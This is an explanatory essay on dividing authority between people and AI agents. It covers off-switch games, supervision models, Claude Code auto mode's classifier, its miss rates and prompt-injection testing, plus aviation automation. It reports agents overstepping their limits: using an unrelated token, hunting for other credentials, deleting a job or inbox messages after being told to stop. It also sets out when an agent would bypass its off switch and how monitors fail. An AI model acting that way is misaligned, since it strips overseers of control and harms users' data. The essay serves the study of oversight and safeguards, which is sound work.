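Scerri and his colleagues replaced the fixed rule with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step D, which changes the deadline, for example by postponing the meeting. To compare strategies, they estimated how good each party's decision would be, how likely the human is to answer by a given time, how much harm waiting does, and the benefits and drawbacks of moving the deadline.

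The agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of having the person decide. Suppose the administrator's decision is worth $40 more than the agent's, and each minute of waiting costs $1. The users took about five minutes to answer at their workstations and about an hour on a handheld device. If her chance of answering is the same every minute, waiting one more minute while she is at her workstation brings roughly a 1 in 5 chance of gaining $40. That chance is worth $8, more than the $1 cost, so the agent should wait. If she is using a handheld device, the chance is about 1 in 60, worth 67 cents, so the agent shouldn't wait.

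None of this changes while the agent waits, so if waiting was worthwhile in the first minute, it is still worthwhile in the fiftieth, and a time limit would only make things worse. A limit makes sense when delay becomes more harmful over time, as it does in the full-disk case. Waiting does almost no harm for most of the four hours, then a great deal once the database stops. The agent could clear ten gigabytes of old log files to keep the database running for another hour, giving the administrator more time to reply. The extra hour helps most when she has a moderate chance of replying, because it is unnecessary if she is about to answer and useless if she is on a flight.

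Scerri and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best in every situation. H(5)A does well when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, and very badly when the user's is ten times better. A later version of their assistant chose its strategy according to the situation and ran around the clock for months. They report that it consistently made sensible choices, though they were judging their own system. Users could still forbid particular actions or require it to ask them.

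That last feature matters for safety, because H(5)A is closer to a veto window than to consent. A company that wants approval for irreversible actions therefore has to rule out deletion after a time-out, even if the average result looks good. Mirsky and colleagues suggest transfer-of-control strategies for today's agents, but write that the models would have to account for reversibility, permissions and uncertainty about what the agent's tools will do.

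*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a busy person for it. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches. Another search is worthwhile as long as it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the cost of the person's attention and the expected wait. If success would save $12, a $3 search should have at least a 25% chance of success. This rule works for clarifying questions but not for requests for permission. A search may show whether a second copy of the billing records exists, but it can't authorize the agent to delete the first.

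### The off-switch game

In these models a designer builds the rule into the system. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that decides for itself whether to let a person stop it. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and switching off is worth zero to her.

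Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot asks her first and she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 6 on average by leaving the off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by asking a perfectly rational human before it acts. It does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her, because her answer gives it information about what she wants. If the robot is already certain, it gains nothing by asking a perfectly rational human and does worse by asking one who sometimes makes mistakes, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

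Now let the human err in a share *e* of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is worth

*0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the robot should ask even a rather poor judge. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child an off switch. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler's decision would contain almost no information.

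### What if the person or the agent is wrong?

The 6/13 (46%) threshold is too high for overseers who approve too much. Someone who approves everything is wrong only when the action is bad, which is 30% of the time. That is well below the threshold, yet asking her is worth exactly 1, the same as acting without her. If asking lowers the payoff at all, the robot should act without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds such a penalty for sending a message, which the original game doesn't have.

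Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With a moderate amount of noise in their formula (*β* = 10), she would stop the −20 action 88% of the time and wrongly stop the +10 action 27% of the time. Asking her would then be worth 4.4. People who approve agents' commands seem to err the other way, rarely refusing anything and letting most dangerous commands through. The formula assumes that the human understands what is at stake, but a developer looking at a poisoned build command doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, though somebody still has to estimate them.

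The robot may also misjudge how much it knows. Suppose it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99 when the true figure is 0.7. It calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking a faultless person is worth 9.9, so it would ask only someone who errs in less than about 2% of cases. It would bypass someone who errs in 10%, although asking her is actually worth 5.7 and acting only 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes a more general form of this objection to Carey, who argued that an agent with mistaken beliefs about human rationality or values may resist correction even within the framework that should make it defer.

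Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

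Even a perfectly rational person can be a poor guide if she knows less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the agent can then have reason to bypass her. Suppose an agent has checked an archive and is 95% sure that deleting it is worth +10, with a 5% chance of −20. Deleting it without asking is worth 8.5 on average. The administrator can't see the check and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so she sensibly refuses, which makes asking worth nothing. Showing her the evidence could help, but she may not have time to examine it.

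The game is a good argument for agents that are uncertain about what people want. It is weaker as a safeguard, because the agent defers only if its estimates of itself and of the person are about right. Withholding permission to delete works even if both estimates are wrong.

### When to take control back

The comparison at the start of this section uses the same *p* for every action, but errors may come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output may mislead it again. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, build a model around this possibility.

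They use a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. Suppose an agent normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.4 to that rate. The added amount shrinks by about 63% every hour. If a second incident happens an hour after the first, the rate immediately rises to about 0.65, more than six times the normal level. After three hours without another incident, it falls to about 0.13.

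If the administrator's risk rises sixfold, with *p* going from 0.001 to 0.006, the gain per action rises from $7.40 to $47.40 for a fresh reviewer and from $2.90 to $17.90 for monitoring. Even the tired reviewer who stops only 5% becomes worth $2.40. It may therefore make sense to let an agent work alone most of the time and supervise it closely for a while after a mistake.

To test whether incidents cluster, Yan and colleagues examined records of 163 coding-agent sessions from five software projects. A model that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better, on the 78 sessions they held back for testing, than a model that didn't. The same was true of a second set of 950 runs on other tasks. They call these analyses exploratory, and the 78 sessions contained only 52 incidents. Incidents would also cluster if some sessions were harder than others, even if no error caused another. The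 models adjust for context, but perhaps not for everything that makes a session hard.

The rest of the work is a simulation in which a program learns when to move control between an AI working alone and a more expensive human who works with AI help, and how much checking the human should do. The program's score combines the quality of the project with penalties for work, supervision, risk and handovers. When the AI began in control, the learned policy scored −93.6, better than the −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the human began in control, the policy scored −94.7, better than the −96.0 for keeping the human throughout. Without a memory of when incidents happened, the same learning method scored −97.2 from the human start, worse than keeping the human throughout.

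The amount of supervision the policy recommends depends heavily on its inputs. In runs that began with the AI in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time when incidents had half the baseline tendency to trigger others, 46% at the baseline, and 74% at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the human's fixed cost from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it cut the human's share from 76% to 14%, so a company that misjudged the cost of its supervisors' time by a quarter could end up with much more or much less supervision than the policy would recommend at the true cost.

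The model assumes that checking reduces later incidents and that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly. The second assumption fails if, for example, an auditor discovers lost billing records a year later, and the policy would treat the agent as safe in the meantime. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let incidents build up and make steady supervision more valuable. The policy also sets only the rate of handovers, so at two an hour the average wait is 30 minutes. The researchers state that this isn't an emergency stop.

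*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) uses a simpler trigger for deciding who should be in control. In its driving simulation, either a human or an AI drives until the car breaks a limit, such as one on speed or distance to other vehicles. A learned manager then chooses who continues. It allows for mistakes by either driver and may keep the one who broke the limit. In some cases the team scored up to 187% of what the better driver scored alone. Because the manager acts only after a violation, the limits have to leave enough time to avoid a crash.

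### Which numbers are hardest to estimate

A company can measure the cost of a review by timing it, and doubling that cost from 50 cents to $1 lowers the gain only from $7.40 to $6.90. A tenfold error in the chance of harm changes the gain far more.

| Gain per action over no supervision | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, reviewer stops 80% | $0.20 | $7.40 | $79.40 |
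| Monitoring | $0.20 | $2.90 | $29.90 |
| Consent, reviewer stops 5% | −$0.55 | −$0.10 | $4.40 |

An agent's track record can put an upper limit on *p*, but a tenfold uncertainty is easy to have when failures are rare.

The size of the harm is at least as hard to estimate. An average of $10,000 could mean that every harmful action costs about that much, or that 999 in 1,000 cost nothing and the other costs $10 million. In the second case, with *p* at 1 in 1,000, the $10 million failure happens about once in a million actions, so the company's records will probably include no example of one. The expected value is the same in both cases, but a small company could survive the first and not the second.

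Ordinary records don't contain the reviewer's hit rate or the monitor's share of averted harm, so a company has to estimate both by planting harmful actions, as Anthropic did. Some of the numbers also affect each other. More reviews lower the reviewer's hit rate, and an undetected error may make another more likely.

The calculation also requires putting every benefit and drawback on one scale. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists interruptions, questions, wrong actions and loss of privacy among the drawbacks an assistant should weigh, and recommends either fixing their relative weights in advance or reporting each one separately in its own units. Fixing the weights in advance is sensible, because otherwise a company could adjust the weight given to interruptions until the calculation favoured the arrangement it already wanted. The paper also excludes authorisation from the calculation.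 If the agent doesn't know whether it may act, it can ask, but no expected benefit entitles it to go ahead.

The administrator can sometimes choose between consent and monitoring without exact figures, because she only needs to know whether her hit rate is high enough to make consent the better option. The threshold is 35% when one action in 1,000 is harmful, and 80% when one in 10,000 is. The more reliable the agent is, the higher her hit rate must be for consent to be better than monitoring.

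## Can one task combine approval, fixed limits and independent action?

A single task can combine independent action, approval and fixed limits. For example, an administrator can let an agent look through a server freely, require her approval before it deletes an archive, and give it no access to the customer database.

### Four stages of one job

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can do more or less of the work at each stage, so a designer can choose a separate level of automation for each. The full disk could have this division:

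| Stage | In the disk job | A possible division of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Listing files, sizes and dates | The agent works alone, but can't open folders that hold passwords or customer data |
| Analysing it | Working out which backups have a copy elsewhere | The agent works alone and shows where each copy is |
| Deciding | Choosing what to remove | The agent chooses among log files, and the administrator among archives |
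| Acting | Moving or deleting the files | The agent deletes logs and moves archives, but its account can't delete archives |

The stages still depend on each other. If the agent wrongly concludes that the old billing archive has a duplicate, the administrator will probably choose to delete it. She has full authority over that decision, but the agent's mistake will have largely determined it. This is why, in the table, the agent has to show where each copy is, so that she can open one and check.

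It's also uncertain how well the four stages predict what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher's commentary, agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages are probably more useful as a checklist for the designer than for predicting how the administrator will perform.

### Approving the plan and leaving the execution to the agent

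Many people who use coding agents already divide the work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and classify each one as the user's or Claude's. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

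On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. One instruction led to about ten actions, and sometimes to more than 100. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for users rated as experts at their task and about five for novices. It is somewhat reassuring that the agent did more on its own for experts, because they also recovered better from problems. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. However, people who know a task well may still not know where the agent fails at it.

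These shares measure who made the decisions, not who had the authority to make them. They also give choosing a file name the same weight as choosing to delete a storage volume, because both are execution decisions. At PocketOS, the agent was doing a routine task when it decided to use a token from an unrelated file. The founder could have approved a sensible plan for that task without learning about the token.

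Approving a plan protects the user only if the plan names the irreversible steps and the agent asks again before taking any irreversible step that the plan doesn't name. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. But the agent may not keep to the plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

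### Setting limits before the agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should do more of their overseeing before the agent acts. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and a pattern of harm may become visible only once the harm has happened. They propose that the overseer write down four things in advance:

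- what the agent is for
- what it may and may not do
- which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- when it must hand control back to a person

After each run, she inspects what happened and revises the document. Baum and colleagues add that some mechanism has to make the agent follow the document, such as training, restrictions inside the agent's software, or external limits on its account and network.

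One way to set the limits is to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse them. The administrator might let the agent read file sizes and move backups, require it to ask before deleting an archive, and forbid it from using any credential she didn't give it for the job.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Yan tested whether ordinary users benefit from writing such rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and a trip to the airport. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

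One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The last group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions with none of these consequences ran automatically.

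| | Approving every action | A model reviews first | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules did badly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The few "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered.

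People had good reason to avoid "never", though, because three of the four categories contained both necessary and unnecessary actions. A rule against spending money, for example, would have stopped the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. The fourth category, private information, had no necessary actions, but even there only ten of 35 people chose "never".

The rule writers approved more at the prompt than people who had written no rules, which is harder to explain. Some of the most cautious rule writers had already chosen "never" and so got no prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even counting those whose rules blocked it, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 rule writers (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 people (35%) who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing "ask" made people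 feel that they had already been careful.

The study has several weaknesses. Yan recruited some participants later for the rules group alone, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. The difference between the rules group and the group with a model reviewer was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of the overreach was fairly innocent, and large majorities in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. The results are decent evidence that people put off deciding when they write rules for themselves, but much weaker evidence about rules from a security team that has days to write them and knows which systems matter.

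A person or program also has to decide which rule applies to each action. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by their likely consequences. In simulations with a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan considers this too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. If an agent's account lacks permission to delete archives, that limit doesn't depend on any such judgment.

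### Letting the agent ask

No set of rules covers everything, but an agent could fill the gaps by asking when it is unsure. Usage data on Claude Code show how often it asks, but not whether it asks when the deferral rules require it to. On the most complex goals, it asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary of Anthropic's autonomy study by Cosmic, a software company. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, both rates rose as goals became more complex, and the agent's rose faster. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that, apart from offering a choice of approaches, the agent's most common reasons for stopping were to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%).

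These numbers don't measure whether the agent asks at the right moments. Suppose that in 1,000 turns on hard tasks, it asks a question in 164 and faces a harmful decision in 20. If it is good at recognizing danger, it could ask in all 20 of those turns. If its questions are unrelated to danger, it would ask in only about three of them.

An agent that has no doubts about an action also won't ask about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log, including two in which the agent should have asked first. In one, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In the other, an agent ran into a login error and began searching for other credentials.

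### An automated reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions skip the classifier, which is a language model. Claude can immediately read and search files, and take actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any command. Claude can also edit files inside the project folder, because version control keeps the earlier versions and lets the user review the changes later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

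The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because the agent might justify a dangerous action persuasively, and the contents because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans those contents and warns the agent about anything suspicious. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a piece of information. For example, if the agent names a job to cancel that the user never mentioned, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

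More than 20 rules describe what the classifier should block by default. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using code or credentials that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. The classifier is also supposed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from the shared server. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

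When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

Auto mode therefore lets the agent take low-risk steps independently, applies fixed limits to a few severe ones, checks the rest automatically, and asks for human approval as a last resort. The return to manual approval may be its weak point, because the user has to start approving actions just after the agent has repeatedly tried things that looked dangerous. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all the overreaching actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Users may be more careful when prompts are rare and this one follows a series of blocks, but Anthropic reports no test of that.

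### What the classifier misses

The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, then gives anything flagged a slower assessment. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

The second step also lets through more dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

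In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A general instruction to tidy up some work, for instance, doesn't authorise every destructive way of doing so. The pilots made a similar mistake with the new runway. Anthropic says it tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

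Outside tests have had mixed results. Yan cites the AmPermBench benchmark, in which automated permission systems missed some unauthorized actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, which hid hostile instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, or about two attempts in 2,160 if each model faced all 720. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

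Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his weblog in August 2026 that auto mode was an improvement on constant approval. But it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers, he noted, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on hostile instructions. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch harm hidden in outside software, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage. His criticism seems right for the poisoned build described earlier, where the command looks normal. However, keeping an agent away from the production database would also prevent it from making repairs there.

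### Less harm in auto mode, or different sessions?

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, limited to accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 out of 10 for severity, and an irreversible disaster for the whole company scored 10.

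Serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, though, and the two modes may lead to different kinds of flags. Suppose serious harm happens in 63 of 100,000 sessions in each mode. Under manual approval, the safety systems flag 1,000 sessions, including those 63, so the share is 6.3%. In auto mode, they flag the same number plus another 1,625 in which the classifier stopped an attempt before it did any damage. The share is then 63 in 2,625, or 2.4%, although serious harm is just as common as under manual approval. Anthropic doesn't explain what leads to a flag, so it's unclear how much of the gap could arise this way. Blocked attempts are common enough to matter,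 occurring in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's business customers.

The users may differ as well. People who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves will have more production systems that the agent could damage. But auto mode lets sessions run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one and could make auto mode look worse than it is. Since the study with paid testers also favoured the classifier, auto mode is probably safer than the way most people use prompts, but the 6.3% and 2.4% figures can't establish by how much.

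### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose the company has two copies of the old billing records. On Monday, the agent correctly finds that there are two and deletes one. On Thursday, still relying on Monday's list, it deletes the other. Each deletion appears to remove a duplicate, but together they destroy the records. A limit on the result, such as a rule that one verified copy of every archive must always remain, would prevent this more reliably than reviewing each deletion.

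*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of this kind. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the report contains the raw invoices.

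They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, with one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
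| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined into one statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Joining the steps together seems to have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the data are compatible with no effect. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven out of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fuller displays. Real reviewers see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, so they would probably be less alert.

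A program can keep track of earlier steps more easily than a person can. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files came from which others. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of those steps. When the monitor could block actions, the number of runs in which one agent carried out harmful actions fell from 52 to six out of 120, while the number of harmless runs it completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues used their own test cases, and the monitor detected fewer violations when its records were incomplete.

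Some cumulative harm involves no forbidden action. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a professor's correspondence and declines meetings when her calendar is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students, who tend to write at short notice. She cares about supervising students and would object to the pattern, but she can't see it in any one refusal. She could tell the agent to alert her when it has declined three students in a week, but only if she thinks of this in advance or notices the pattern when she inspects its work.

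Usage statistics can have the same problem. When Anthropic studied agents built by other companies, it had to analyse each action separately and couldn't reconstruct how actions combined over time. It found that only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but under this method the deletions on Monday and Thursday would count as two separate actions, and possibly both as reversible.

### Who checks the automated reviewer?

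Hossain and colleagues warn that a reviewer may accept a monitor's summary of consequences without looking further if it is clear and confidently worded, even when the monitor is wrong. They therefore link every claim in the summary to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether people would notice a false summary.

With auto mode, one model proposes an action, another approves it, and a third grades the session afterwards. If all three share a blind spot, a harmful action could get past them and the records would show no problem.

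People can check the classifier's decisions without an agent waiting for an answer, but reading a random sample of the actions it allowed is unlikely to reveal the harmful ones it missed. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the classifier misses 17% of the harmful ones and blocks 0.4% of the rest. It blocks about 48 actions, which an administrator could read in an afternoon to see whether it is too strict. But the roughly 9,950 actions it allowed include fewer than two harmful ones. If she read 200 of those actions at random, she would have about a 3% chance of finding one that was harmful.

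Planted actions are a better test, especially if someone other than the classifier's developer writes them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety testing company, wrote synthetic attacks on auto mode and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The new misses still matter to an overseer, because updating the reviewer can change which actions it misses, just as updating the agent can. A company could build a set of planted actions from its own near misses and rerun it whenever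 either model changes.

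## When is it safer for the machine to have the last word?

When auto mode blocks a command, the user can still run it herself, so a person keeps the last word. This fits the first principle of what Billings called human-centred automation, that the human operator must be in command. He held this partly because the pilot is legally responsible, and partly because flying involves surprises no designer has planned for, such as the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 in 1989. People can reason by analogy in unfamiliar situations, and he thought computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood areas.

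As an exception to his principle, Billings would let automation take command in situations people had defined beforehand, as long as the pilot could easily override it. He expected proposals to let warning systems for terrain, other traffic and wind shear act by themselves, but he left open whether anyone should permit it.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, reads the principle more strictly and argues against applying it everywhere. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) holds that a person has final authority only up to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, so even giving the person a window in which to veto the machine's action breaks the principle. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "final authority" means. Most of Inagaki's examples involve a machine that acts when the pilot is silent, which is much milder than acting against the pilot's explicit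 objection.

Inagaki's general argument comes from the engineer William Rouse, who observed in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare for a machine when they most need its help. If a pilot had time to instruct and monitor an aid, she could probably do the task without it. Some experiments that Inagaki cites support this. Tired participants with several tasks were less likely to turn on automation even when they were supposed to, and letting people decide when to turn it on worked less well when workload could jump suddenly. But in another experiment, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to use the automation. Inagaki also concedes that a computer that can take over can fail, so its operator may have to monitor it on top of her other work.

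### An engine fails just before take-off

Inagaki's main case is an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. Before each take-off, the crew calculate a decision speed, V1. If the engine fails below V1, they should stop. At V1 or above, they should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing, because there may be too little runway left to stop. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide what to do, and begin stopping the aircraft. Inagaki notes that badly judged attempts to stop end in runway overruns every year.

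Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains four knots a second, and the pilot takes two seconds to react. If the alert comes at 80 knots, she starts braking at 88, with plenty of runway left. If it comes at 137, she starts braking at 145, which is too late. A computer that reacts in half a second would start at 139, just below V1. Near V1, waiting for more information in effect commits the pilot to continuing the takeoff.

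The computer can also be wrong, because the alert may be false. Pilots may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure, or they may hesitate. Inagaki's model compares the expected loss from each way of deciding after an alert. It accounts for these possibilities and for the different losses from wrong and late decisions.

The following invented numbers illustrate the comparison. Four alerts in five are real. A mishandled real failure does 100 units of harm, and a needless stop does 1 at low speed and 5 near V1, where braking is more dangerous. The computer stops the takeoff immediately at every alert. The pilot recognises nine false alerts in ten. She mishandles one real failure in 1,000 when she has time to think, but one in ten near V1.

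| When the alert comes | Expected loss if the pilot decides | Expected loss if the computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Just below V1 | 8.10 | 1.00 |

The pilot is the better choice at low speed because she avoids most needless stops. Near V1 she would have to mishandle fewer than about one real failure in 90 to do as well as the computer. These results match Inagaki's proof for his model that the pilot should decide far below V1, the computer should decide close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate, and the better choice in between depends on the situation.

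The answer also depends heavily on how often the sensor's alerts are false. If nine in ten were false, the pilot's expected loss just below V1 would be 1.45 and the computer's 4.50, so the pilot should decide after all. Inagaki proves that, under his assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide, but an airline would need good figures for its own alerts and pilots to work out when each should.

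An "engine failure" message means abort the takeoff before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message when there is little time. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, improving the display alone didn't make people's decisions as accurate as switching authority between person and computer did.

### Consent given in advance

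Time can also run out after a pilot makes the right decision. In 1995, a Boeing 757 that had strayed off course near Cali, Colombia, was descending towards a mountain when its ground warning sounded. The pilot pulled up at once and applied full thrust, but he forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels that slow the aircraft, and the plane hit the mountain. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

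Such a mechanism would have acted without an instruction, but it would have helped the pilot do what he was trying to do. Inagaki suggests that automation may take life-saving actions like this if the operator approved them beforehand. Prior approval is a form of consent, given when the operator can think about the decision. The action must be specific enough for her to know what she is approving, such as "retract the speed brakes when I apply full thrust" rather than "do whatever seems safest."

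For emergencies that leave a person no time to veto the machine's action, Inagaki adds a level 6.5 to Sheridan's scale, at which the machine tells the person what it is about to do and does it immediately. The message reduces the risk that the person mistakes the action for a fault and fights it.

### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, rolls the wings level if necessary and pulls up. It activates automatically, so it works even if the pilot is unconscious, but the pilot can override it, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article. Asia Times reports that the system returns control to the pilot once the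 aircraft reaches a safe altitude.

The system needs to act late. Suppose a diving aircraft needs three seconds to pull out and the pilot needs two seconds to react. A pilot who notices the danger less than five seconds before impact can't recover, but an automatic pull-up can still save the aircraft if it starts with at least three seconds left. If the system waits until just over three seconds remain, it will hardly ever take control from a pilot who would have recovered alone. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted earlier would constantly interrupt them and give them a reason to switch it off.

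Dekker and Woods objected that a fixed alarm usually comes too early or too late for a person to use. Auto GCAS mostly avoids this problem because no person has to respond, and because the aircraft's speed, its angle and the ground ahead determine the threshold, which is the latest moment for a pull-up.

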